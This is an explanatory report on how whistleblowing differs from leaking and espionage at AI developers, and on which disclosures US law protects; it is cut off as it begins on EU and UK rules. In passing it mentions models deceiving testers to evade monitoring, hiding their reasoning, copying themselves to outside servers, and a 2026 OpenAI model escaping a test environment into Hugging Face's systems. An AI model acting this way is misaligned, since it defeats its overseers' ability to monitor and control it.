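# Distinguishing whistleblowing from leaking by insiders at AI developers

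## What separates whistleblowing, leaking and espionage?

Whistleblowing, leaking and espionage all involve passing on information that an organisation wants to keep to itself. Whistleblowers report wrongdoing or danger to someone who might stop it. Leakers disclose confidential material without permission. Spies secretly hand it to a foreign power. The categories overlap. A nurse who sends a newspaper her hospital's unpublished death figures is both blowing the whistle and leaking, and which word people use will depend on whether they side with her or her employer.

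Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) face an awkward version of this problem, because an insider can easily have two kinds of information on the same laptop: information that would show the public that a system is dangerous, and information that would let a rival company or a foreign state build the same system without paying for the research. An insider here means a current or former employee, a contractor, or an outside evaluator working inside the company, with access to its non-public information.

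### Two definitions of whistleblowing

Hersh (2002), in *Whistleblowers Heroes or Traitors*, found some consensus on the features of whistleblowing but no universally agreed definition. Near and Miceli (1985), in *Organizational Dissidence*, defined it as current or former members of an organisation disclosing "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employers' control, to people or organisations "that may be able to effect action". *The Sound of Silence*, from the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada, calls this perhaps the most frequently used definition.

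Near and Miceli's definition requires that the discloser belong, or have belonged, to the organisation and lack the authority to stop the practice himself. He may stay anonymous, and he may even have a duty to report. Near and Miceli count auditors as whistleblowers, and mention one at the US Defense Department who said he had to accept an unwanted transfer after reporting overpriced aircraft parts. The discloser must also think the organisation has no right to engage in the practice. An employee who merely suggests a better way of doing things is not a whistleblower. Nor is one who steals or embezzles, since Near and Miceli distinguish whistleblowing from acts that employees intend to harm the organisation.

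Near and Miceli found it harder to decide who must receive the report. Some earlier writers had counted only complaints to outsiders as whistleblowing, while others had also counted internal complaints that went beyond the immediate supervisor. Near and Miceli included both internal and external complaints, partly because nobody had yet compared the two kinds properly, and partly because a report to anyone can threaten an organisation by showing that somebody knows about the wrongdoing.

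The definition does not require that the accusation be true, that the discloser mean well, or that he disclose no more than necessary. The paper opens with a disgruntled employee who tells the press about flaws in a nuclear plant. He meets the definition even though a reader might attribute his complaint to resentment.

Jubb (1999), in *Whistleblowing*, argued for a narrower definition with six required elements. He described whistleblowing as a "dissenting act of public accusation" that requires disloyalty to the organisation accused. A working paper in accounting, also called *Whistleblowing*, compares the two definitions and observes that Jubb's emphasises dissent. Taken literally, his description excludes an engineer who calls the company hotline, because she has accused nobody in public. It also fits an auditor poorly, because reporting is part of his job and so hardly disloyal.

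Near and Miceli's wider definition suits AI developers better than Jubb's, because it includes reports to an internal hotline, and a company can punish an employee for one of those as easily as for a call to a regulator. Jubb's definition does pick out the point at which loyalty to an employer conflicts with duty to everyone else, which is where the hard cases cluster. The wider definition needs one adjustment, however. It covers practices, meaning things an organisation does wrong, but an AI model can turn out to be dangerous although nobody has broken a rule or behaved badly. An insider who reports such a danger is doing much the same thing as one who reports a fraud. Whistleblowing in this setting is therefore an insider's disclosure of suspected wrongdoing *or danger* to someone who may be able to act on it.

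### The two senses of "leak"

A leak, in the wide sense, is any disclosure of confidential information without the owner's permission, whatever its purpose. The narrow sense covers only wrongful disclosures and implies that the leaker deserves punishment. The American Constitution Society (2018) objected to the narrow usage, arguing that people in power say "leaker" to imply wrongdoing and possibly crime. It wanted Reality Winner, who was then in jail awaiting trial for sharing a classified report on Russian cyberattacks, to be called a "whistleblower" instead. Norris (2013) used the same contrast between the two words in the title *Bad "Leaker" or Good "Whistleblower"?*

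Much public argument starts with the wide sense of "leaker" and ends with the narrow one. People call someone a leaker because he gave out a document without permission, then conclude that he cannot be a whistleblower because leakers betray their trust. That conclusion depends on the narrow sense, but nobody has shown that he did anything wrong.

Frances Haugen, a former data scientist at Facebook, copied thousands of internal research documents about harm to teenagers' mental health, filed a complaint with the US financial regulator and testified to Congress under her own name. ClearanceJobs, a site for people with US security clearances, presents her as a whistleblower and treats "the leaker" as a separate type, because it says whistleblowers stay within recognisable legal and institutional frameworks and accept personal exposure. That may be a fair test of good conduct, but Haugen also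 leaked in the wide sense of the word, because she copied documents and passed them on without Facebook's permission. Calling her a whistleblower and not a leaker makes sense only if "leaker" already means someone who did wrong.

Edward Snowden took documents from the US National Security Agency and gave them to journalists in 2013. According to PEN America's *Secret Sources* (2015), officials of both parties criticised him for failing to raise his concerns internally, implying that he had thereby given up any claim to protection as a whistleblower. This criticism uses the route he took to decide whether he counts as a whistleblower. The US government is also inconsistent about unlawful disclosures, and *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013) set out to explain why it both condemns and condones them.

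In *Leaker Traitor Whistleblower Spy*, an article on Snowden, Chelsea Manning and the US constitution's protection of free speech, the law professor Mary-Rose Papandrea (2014) distinguished people who leak "with the purpose and effect of contributing to the public debate" from people who give national security information to foreign countries or organisations. In her view, a leaker can be a defender of the public interest, so calling someone a leaker does not settle whether they are one. That is a good reason to keep to the wide sense of "leak", in which some leaks are whistleblowing and others are gossip or theft. Some whistleblowing, such as a report to the company's own hotline, is not a leak.

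### Espionage

Ebert (2025) notes in *Playing the Same Game* that "spying" has no standard definition either. She uses "classic spying" to mean secretly disclosing classified information to foreign agents who are working against the spy's own country. Most AI secrets belong to companies and are not classified, so the nearest legal term is economic espionage, which in US law means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agent. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. If no foreign government is involved, an employee who sells a trade secret to a competitor may be a thief but has not committed economic espionage.

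Techdirt's *It's Dangerous For Free Speech When We Confuse Leakers With Spies* quotes the lawyer James Goodale, who defines espionage by the recipient, so that telling the enemy counts but telling the press does not. Papandrea gives two further reasons for separating espionage from leaks to the press. Traditional espionage is a secret exchange, so it cannot add to public debate, and after a public leak the government at least knows what its enemies know.

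Ebert quotes Papandrea but rejects her view, arguing that a leaker and a spy both take protected material and send it out, and that their acts differ only in who receives it. Published leaks also reach foreign intelligence services, which read newspapers. Ebert imagines a secret surveillance method being revealed. Whether a spy or a newspaper reveals it, the adversary can avoid it and the Americans lose the method. If a spy reveals it, the adversary can also feed false information through it, because the Americans don't know to stop trusting it. So publication may do less harm than spying, but it still does harm, and Ebert thinks the law should account for the difference through the size of the penalty. US law already does this to a degree, with a maximum of life imprisonment or death for disclosure to foreign agents and ten years for other disclosures.

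This is a serious argument, and it is strongest when the public needs to know the same fact that an adversary wants. Surveillance programmes are often like that. If citizens learn that their government can listen to a certain kind of phone, the government's targets learn it too and can change phones. AI secrets vary, and many are not like that.

The charge a prosecutor brings is a poor guide to whether a case is leaking or espionage. *Prosecuting Leaks Under U.S. Law* (2015) explains that no US criminal statute deals specifically with national security leaks, so the government has had to prosecute them under laws that Congress designed for graver offences such as spying. The American Scholar's *Leaks and Consequences* goes further and argues that later reinterpretation of the law led the government to equate leakers with spies.

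### Five features to compare

Because the labels are so contested, it is more useful to examine five features of a disclosure: what the insider discloses (content), who receives it (recipient), how it reaches them (channel), why the insider discloses it (purpose), and whether the insider discloses more than is needed to raise the concern (excess).

Near and Miceli's definition of whistleblowing includes both the content of a disclosure and its recipient. The recipient matters because of what they can do with the information. A safety regulator can order a fix, while a rival's research director can only copy. Disclosers care about this too. In a survey of US federal employees that Near and Miceli cite, about 80% of respondents put the prospect of achieving something among the two things that would matter most in deciding whether to report, compared with about 40% for protection from retaliation.

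A channel is the route that a disclosure takes, such as a hotline, a regulator's portal or a journalist. It differs from the recipient, because a disclosure can reach the same recipient by different routes. A regulator may learn of a danger through its own portal or from a newspaper, but the newspaper also informs the public. The officials who criticised Snowden cared most about the channel.

Purpose is central to Papandrea's distinction but absent from Near and Miceli's definition. The Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada reports that experts find the line between good and bad disclosures "thin and fuzzy", because people judge by the type of act reported and by whether the whistleblower seemed to want personal gain. Outsiders have to guess at that motive from what the person did.

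Excessive disclosure gets the least attention, though it may deserve the most in AI cases. Coleen Rowley, an FBI lawyer, wrote a detailed memo in 2002 on how headquarters had dismissed warnings before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and sent it up her chain of command and then to a Senate committee. ClearanceJobs praises the memo for focusing precisely on the failure she had witnessed. Someone who copies an entire shared drive to prove one cover-up may send it to the same recipient for the same purpose, and still do damage that Rowley did not.

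### What insiders at AI developers hold

An AI developer's secrets differ greatly in how much they would help a rival and how much the public would learn from them about danger. Any ranking of them is rough, and the details of a particular document can change where it belongs.

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, help a rival most. Anyone who copies them can run the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. A thief who takes them from a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) gets the product of all its spending on chips, data and research in one set of files. Yet the public would learn almost nothing from reading the weights. A skilled outsider could use them to run the model and test it for dangerous behaviour, but could do many of those tests on the developer's own machines without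 taking a copy.

A model's architecture is its layout, and its training methods are the recipe for training it, including the code, the choice of data and the settings. These are worth less than finished weights because a rival needs its own chips and staff to use them, but they are much easier to carry. An employee can memorise the one trick that made a training run succeed, and a single sentence about it might save a competitor months. Architecture and training methods usually reveal little about danger, though sometimes the method itself is the problem. If a company trained a model in a way that taught it to hide its reasoning, the public would have good cause to know. The insider could state that fact without handing over the code.

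Incident records, by contrast, are some of the best evidence of danger, because they document harm that has happened or nearly happened, such as a break-in, a misuse of the model, or an AI system getting out of its test environment. A rival gains little from these logs and reports beyond some warning about mistakes to avoid. The risk is that technical details in a log may reveal a security hole that the company has not yet closed, and an attacker could use it.

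The case for disclosing test results is more mixed. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone attack a computer network or make a weapon, and for dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving the people who run the test. The public can learn a great deal from the results, especially where they contradict what the company has said. Rivals can also learn how far ahead the company is, though a score does not show them how to reach it. The raw material behind a score can be more harmful to release than the score. If a model gave a working answer to a question about weapons, the transcript is dangerous no matter who holds it, and an insider who wants to prove the risk has to decide whether to include it.

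Internal commitments are the promises and rules a company sets for itself, such as the level of risk at which it would halt a project, who must approve a release, and what it told its board. If an insider disclosed them, rivals would learn something about release dates and strategy but almost nothing about how to build a model, and the public would learn whether the company keeps its promises. This is evidence about conduct and only indirectly about danger, since a company can break a promise without causing harm, or build something unsafe while keeping all of them.

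So a warning mostly doesn't need the weights and methods, the information that would help a rival most. This makes Ebert's argument about state secrets weaker when applied to AI developers, because an insider can often warn people without revealing much, which someone exposing a surveillance programme cannot do. It also makes it more significant when an insider takes more than the warning needs. If the test log is enough to support a concern about a skipped test, taking the training code in the same folder calls for an explanation. The explanation may be innocent, such as haste or fear of losing access before sorting the files.

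The table below applies the five features to six invented acts. A plus means the feature counts towards whistleblowing, a minus means it counts against it, and a question mark means it could go either way. Posting the model's weights is the hardest act to classify. The engineer alleges a real danger, and some of the people who download the model might be able to act on it, so a defender could call this whistleblowing. But the engineer has also given every rival the company's most valuable possession, when a few pages of test results might have supported the claim just as well.

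| Invented act | Content | Recipient | Channel | Purpose | Excess | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer reports a skipped safety test to the company hotline | + test log | + compliance staff | + hotline | + get the test done | + none | Whistleblowing, no leak |
| A researcher sends a regulator the record of an incident that the company hid, after blacking out the code | + incident record | + regulator | + regulator's portal | + start an inquiry | + none | Whistleblowing and a leak |
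| A former employee gives a journalist alarming test results, with the training code in the same folder | ? test results and methods | ? journalist, who can publish but cannot order a fix | ? private message | + warn the public | − training code | Whistleblowing and a leak, with excess |
| A contractor tells a gossip account the design of the next model | − architecture | − curious strangers | − social media | − show off | − all of it | Leak only |
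| An engineer posts the weights online, saying that the model is dangerous and outsiders must test it | − weights | ? everyone, rivals included | − open website | + expose a danger | − nearly all of it | Leak; whistleblowing open to dispute |
| An engineer secretly sells the weights to a buyer, knowing that the buyer acts for a foreign government | − weights | − foreign agent | − covert transfer | − money | − all of it | Economic espionage |

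## Which disclosures does United States law protect?

The United States has no general law protecting whistleblowers in private companies. It has many narrow ones, each protecting certain people who report certain things to certain recipients. An insider who fails to meet any one of these conditions usually has no protection. For example, a safety tester at a California AI company could be protected if she gave a test log to the state's Attorney General, but lose her job for giving the same log to a reporter.

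The laws also protect against different things. Some forbid employers to fire, demote or otherwise punish someone for a disclosure. Others grant immunity, so the employer cannot sue and prosecutors cannot bring charges over the secrets disclosed, but an insider with immunity can still lose their job.

California's laws matter most, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there.

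### Managers and company hotlines

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects employees of any company who report suspected lawbreaking. Under Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), an employee can report to a manager with authority over him, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. A report to a company hotline is therefore protected if the person who answers has that authority. The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a breach of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation, so he is still protected if he is mistaken but had good grounds for his belief.

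The statute protects an employee whether or not reporting is part of his job. That matters at AI developers, where the people most likely to find a problem are often those paid to look for one. The statute also forbids an employer to punish someone because it believes he may disclose something later. On top of other remedies, an employer that retaliates owes the employee a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, which is a small sum for a frontier developer.

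In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, which added rules that apply only to AI companies. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for a protected disclosure, and may not use a policy or contract to prevent one.

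A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and contractors do not qualify. Such incidents include theft of model weights or loss of control over a model, if someone is hurt as a result, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Someone who tests models for knowledge of weapons surely qualifies, but an engineer who keeps the training computers running probably does not, even if she is the first to see something alarming.

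The statute also sets a high bar for danger. A covered employee needs reasonable grounds for thinking that the company's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety, and the danger has to come from a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

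- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition would not cover a chatbot that led a hundred users to harm themselves over a year, because the harm did not come from a single incident.

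A covered employee can instead report a breach of SB 53's own transparency rules, a standard that is much easier to meet. A large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework and comply with it. No frontier developer may make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a large developer's framework promises an outside review before every release, and the company then releases a model without one. The employee can report this without estimating how many people might die, because failing to follow the framework is itself a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million.

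SB 53 turns some broken promises into breaches of law. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports such a breach, as SB 53 expressly confirms. SB 53 therefore also helps people who are not covered employees, and few people are.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for both kinds of report. The company must send the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation, and share reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except any whom the report accuses. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected by the ban on retaliation. An employee with a sincere but weakly supported concern can therefore report it, but would be wise to stay anonymous.

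SB 53 protects a report to a colleague with authority to investigate, but only if that colleague is also a covered employee, and a human resources officer may well not be one.

### Whom SB 53 leaves out

Winshell (2025) argued in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

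Supporters of SB 53 can find two replies in its text. First, in the act's findings, the Legislature argued for "targeted interventions" that balance the benefits of AI against material risks and avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. This explains why the law spares small companies, but not why it leaves out most of the staff of large ones. The better reply is that the staff it leaves out keep their rights under section 1102.5, because SB 53 adds to existing rights without removing any.

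The strength of that reply depends on what the employee sees. Suppose an engineer who maintains the training computers notices a model trying to copy itself to an outside server, and her managers do nothing. If the company's published framework required it to stop the training run, she can report a violation under section 1102.5. If the framework does not address the situation and no other law forbids it, neither statute protects her, though SB 53 might protect a colleague on the safety team who reported the same thing. SB 53 gives safety staff real rights, including the right to ask a court for a quick order against retaliation, so Winshell's word "illusion" is too strong. But the criticism about eligibility is correct, and nothing about the danger justifies treating the two employees differently.

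### Lawyers

A careful insider will want to show the documents to a lawyer before reporting anything. Neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 lists a private lawyer as a recipient, but the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 grants immunity for showing documents to one. The immunity is in the federal criminal code at 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), two sections after the offence in GovInfo's *§ 1831. Economic espionage*.

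The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local government official "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity also covers disclosing the secret in a court document filed under seal. Contractors and consultants get the same immunity as employees.

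Each condition excludes some insiders. An engineer who posts an open letter to a regulator has not written in confidence, and a journalist is not an eligible recipient even if the engineer sends the letter privately. The word "solely" sets the most demanding condition, because it excludes someone who copies training code partly to report a fraud and partly to use it at his next job. The insider must also suspect a violation of law, so giving a government official a trade secret to prove a danger that breaks no law does not qualify.

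Courts have applied the immunity in at least one employment dispute. Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* describes a 2018 ruling in Pennsylvania, where a dismissed manager had sued her former employer for discrimination. The employer responded that she had kept trade secrets and passed some to her lawyer through a company laptop. The court found that the immunity covered this disclosure, which she had made under a court order. Because of that order, the case gives little evidence of how courts would treat an employee who takes files on her own initiative. Wallerstein and Stabile, in *Navigating whistleblower immunity for trade secret misappropriation*, report that the immunity also defeats claims under state trade secret law, as the statute's wording suggests.

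The immunity applies only to trade secret law, so an employer might still bring a claim for breach of a confidentiality agreement. It also doesn't excuse unlawful access, such as an engineer breaking into a colleague's account to get an incident log.

Immunity from a trade secret lawsuit does not stop an employer from firing the employee. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5, does not apply to an employer's rules protecting trade secrets, or to actions against employees who break them. An engineer could give a state regulator a trade secret in confidence, as evidence of a crime, and be immune from a trade secret lawsuit. His employer could still dismiss him and argue that it was punishing him for disclosing the secret rather than for reporting the crime. SB 53 has no such exception, so the employees it covers are in a stronger position.

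Disclosing more than a report needs is legally risky as well as harder to justify ethically. An engineer who leaves the training code out of his report gives his employer a much weaker case against him.

Employers are supposed to tell staff about the immunity in any contract that governs confidential information, or refer them to a policy that explains it. An employer that sues an employee under the federal act cannot recover extra damages or legal fees if it did not give that employee notice.

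### State and federal agencies

An insider who suspects a crime or a breach of regulations is best protected if they report it to a government agency. Section 1102.5 covers reports to any "government or law enforcement agency", and the trade-secret immunity covers confidential reports to federal, state and local officials.

SB 53's list is shorter. Outside the company, a covered employee may report to the California Attorney General, including through a state hotline, or to "a federal authority". The list does not include the Office of Emergency Services, even though SB 53 makes that office responsible for collecting reports of critical safety incidents, including reports from the public. An employee who sends the office evidence of lawbreaking can still rely on section 1102.5, but one who reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law loses protection. It is safer to send the report to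 the Attorney General, who may pass it to other agencies.

SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law and requires the Attorney General to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing a report on. These protections weaken a developer's case for treating a report to the Attorney General as a leak to competitors.

One federal rule deals directly with contracts that keep insiders quiet. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report, or threatening to, breaks the rule. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) traces the SEC's rules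 on buying silence to the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

The rule is useful to AI insiders when a developer has misled investors about a danger. Suppose a developer tells investors that it has tested whether a model can help people make biological weapons, and it has not. An employee who knows this can tell the SEC, and the developer cannot use his confidentiality agreement to stop him. But the rule protects communication about securities violations. If the developer told investors the truth about a reckless plan, or told them nothing and had no duty to disclose it, there may be no violation to report.

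### Dangers that break no law

Most of these protections depend on suspected illegality, which is the main gap in American law for AI insiders. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter about this gap. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations, but the risks that worried them weren't illegal yet.

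The gap is wide because legislators write rules after they understand a danger, and AI developers are often the first to see one. A company might find that its newest model hides its intentions from testers, decide that the problem is tolerable and carry on. An employee who thinks this decision is reckless may be unable to name any law the company has broken. In an older industry, she might have more rules to cite, such as emissions limits or inspection requirements.

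In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that if an employee had seen the risk beforehand and warned the government, her legal position would have been unclear. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects reports of a "substantial and specific" danger only when government employees make them, and laws for private-sector workers tend to cover particular kinds of wrongdoing.

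SB 53 might not have helped her either. She would have had to be a covered employee with reasonable grounds to expect more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A serious break-in at another technology company could fall far short of that. Her best argument would have been that OpenAI was breaching its own published framework, if that was true.

Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception to a pattern of state laws that protect only reports of legal violations. Illinois is another exception, because an amendment to its general Whistleblower Act has protected good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety since January 2025. Both states have also passed safety laws for frontier AI. Whatever those laws add, an insider in either state can rely on general whistleblower law when reporting such dangers, even if she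 does not work on a safety team.

### Congress and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Existing law is vague about reports to Congress. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who testifies before, or gives information to, a public body that is conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry. A congressional committee holding a hearing seems to qualify, but protection for an unprompted letter to a senator is less certain. SB 53 does not define "a federal authority", so it is unclear whether the term includes Congress. A member of Congress is plausibly a "government official" under the trade-secret immunity, which covers only reports of suspected lawbreaking.

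The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S.1792, would settle the question by protecting reports to any member or committee of Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The House has a companion bill with the same list of government recipients, according to Congress.wiki. Grassley's office said in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill was a response to restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements, and that 22 groups had endorsed it.

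The bill covers two categories of information. One is an "AI security vulnerability", a failure or lapse in security that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology "by theft or other means". An engineer who reports that visitors can copy the model weights from an unlocked terminal would clearly be reporting one. In this case whistleblowing also helps protect secrets, since the engineer is trying to stop a theft.

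An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, stresses that an insider would not have to prove that anyone broke the law. Luskin describes the test as good faith, but the bill requires a reasonable belief, which is a little stricter. Sayidali and colleagues, who support the bill, add that the phrase "substantial and specific" has been in federal whistleblower law for decades and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. An insider could therefore report a danger well below SB 53's threshold.

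The bill's wording still has a flaw. When a danger breaks no law, the "violation" is the company's failure to respond to it. An engineer who tells her manager about such a danger the day after finding it is reporting before the company has had a chance to respond. Read literally, the bill might not protect that first report, even though everybody should want her to make it. A court might well read the bill more generously, but Congress could fix the problem by protecting reports of the danger itself.

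Besides Congress, the permitted recipients are the Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement agencies, the insider's supervisor, and anyone else at the employer who the insider reasonably believes has authority to investigate or act. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, a much larger group than SB 53's covered employees. It might not cover an outside evaluator who works inside a developer but is paid by a separate testing organisation. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the covered individual for work, so the evaluator's employer would be the testing organisation. He might have no claim against the developer if it revoked his access in retaliation.

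Under the bill, an insider who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If 180 days passed without a final decision, he could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. If he won, he would be entitled to his job back with the same seniority, double his lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes his legal costs. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes that the bill offers no reward for reporting, unlike the SEC's programme for securities fraud. Without a reward, the insider would at least avoid the accusation that he reported for the money.

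No contract, including an agreement to take disputes to private arbitration, could waive these rights. Otherwise, an employer could use an arbitration agreement to keep a retaliation case out of open court.

But the bill protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure, and it does not extend the trade-secret immunity. An insider who gave Congress a trade secret to prove a danger that breaks no law could face an argument that the disclosure was misappropriation and therefore not lawful. Congress could fix this by extending the immunity in section 1833(b) to everything the bill allows people to report. Until then, an insider would be safer describing the danger without revealing the secret, if possible.

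Grassley tried to pass S.1792 in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026. Any single senator can block a bill under that procedure, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains in covering a different bill. Legal 500 described S.1792 as still pending on 5 November.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They praise the amendment for covering contractors, although S.1792 as introduced already covered them.

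### Could Congress displace the state protections?

Federal law can override state law on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. The contract exception could matter to a company that sells AI to the military.

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the order also threatened some federal funding, and that Florida's Republican governor replied that an executive order can't block states. Federal pressure has still had some effect. A Utah bill that would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then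 wrote to a Utah Senate leader to oppose it, and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Congress poses the more serious threat. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It included a three-year freeze on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, which labour groups and AI safety advocates opposed (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The draft also contained its own whistleblower protections. Its sponsors later split it into separate bills and put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. Trahan's office confirmed that this bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).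 In September Obernolte still hoped for a committee hearing in November.

California's ban on retaliating against whistleblowers might well survive the FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast, Section 9(b) of the Act would bar states from imposing obligations on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. A ban on retaliation is none of these. California also keeps SB 53's whistleblower provisions in its Labor Code, separately from the transparency rules.

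One of SB 53's two grounds for a protected disclosure is a breach of its transparency rules. If Congress displaced those rules, an insider could no longer report a breach of them, and an ordinary engineer would lose the protection that section 1102.5 now gives her for doing so. Section 1102.5 also protects reports of federal violations, so if the FRONTIER Act required developers to publish and follow plans similar to those SB 53 requires, she could report a breach of that federal duty instead. The worst outcome for insiders would be a federal law that replaced the state duties with weaker ones.

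The text may also change. Broadband Breakfast reports that, under a summary Trahan issued on 19 November, more protective state laws would stand. Anthropic has circulated its own draft federal bill. The podcast host Wiblin criticises it because it would stop states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports. He says that it would undo most of the California, Illinois and New York laws, and that Anthropic has since promised to rewrite the pre-emption language.

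### Outside safety groups, the press and the public

None of the laws discussed here protects an AI insider for taking a warning to an outside safety group, because such a group is neither the insider's manager nor a government agency. This is so even though a non-profit laboratory may understand a dangerous test result far better than a prosecutor would. The trade-secret immunity does allow disclosure to an official "directly or indirectly", so an insider who used an expert purely as a confidential go-between to a regulator could argue that the immunity applies. Relying on that argument would be risky, and it would fail if the insider's real aim was to get the expert's opinion.

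SB 53, section 1102.5 and S.1792 do not protect disclosures to journalists. All three list recipients who could investigate or correct the problem, and a newspaper can do neither directly. Under these statutes, an insider who tells a journalist about a clear crime has no more protection than one who passes on gossip. If he tells a regulator and then the press, the employer may not punish him for telling the regulator but can still try to punish him for telling the press.

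Neither SB 53 nor S.1792 contains a right to criticise the company in public. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage, not the law, with making OpenAI back down. SB 53 would now stop a frontier developer from using such an agreement to keep a covered employee from going to the Attorney General.

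These limits sensibly protect trade secrets, since a regulator can read a secret without passing it to a competitor, while publication in a newspaper can't be undone. But the law excludes the press even when the disclosure wouldn't help a competitor, as when an insider reveals only that a company skipped a safety test. It also makes no exception for an insider who has told every permitted recipient and found that none will act.

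In the table below, "yes" means that disclosure to that recipient is protected if the insider and the information also qualify. Rule 21F-17 separately protects communicating with the SEC about securities violations.

| Recipient | Section 1102.5: suspected lawbreaking | SB 53: catastrophic risk or a breach of its transparency rules; covered employees only | Trade-secret immunity: suspected lawbreaking, in confidence | S.1792, not yet law: security lapse, federal violation or mishandled danger |
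|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Company hotline | Yes, if the person answering can investigate or correct the problem | Yes, if the person answering is a covered employee who can investigate; large developers must offer an anonymous channel | No | Yes, if the person answering can investigate or act |
| The insider's lawyer | No | No | Yes | No |
| State agency | Yes | Attorney General only | Yes | Yes, if it is a regulator or law enforcement agency |
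| Federal agency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it is a regulator or law enforcement agency |
| Congress | Yes, if it is holding an inquiry; otherwise unclear | Unclear | Probably | Yes |
| Outside safety group | No | No | No, except perhaps as a confidential go-between to an official | No |
| Press | No | No | No | No |
| Public | No | No | No | No |

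## What do European and British rules protect?

An AI insider in Paris or London can sometimes take a warning to a newspaper and still be legally protected, which is very hard to do in San Francisco. The difference comes from three sets of rules. A European Union (EU) directive on whistleblowers covers the EU's 27 member states. The European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty, binds those countries and 19 others, including Britain. Britain also has its own statute, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which matters for AI because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

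### Reporting to the company or an authority

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law. An engineer in Paris would therefore rely on a French statute, which can give more protection than the directive requires, but not less.

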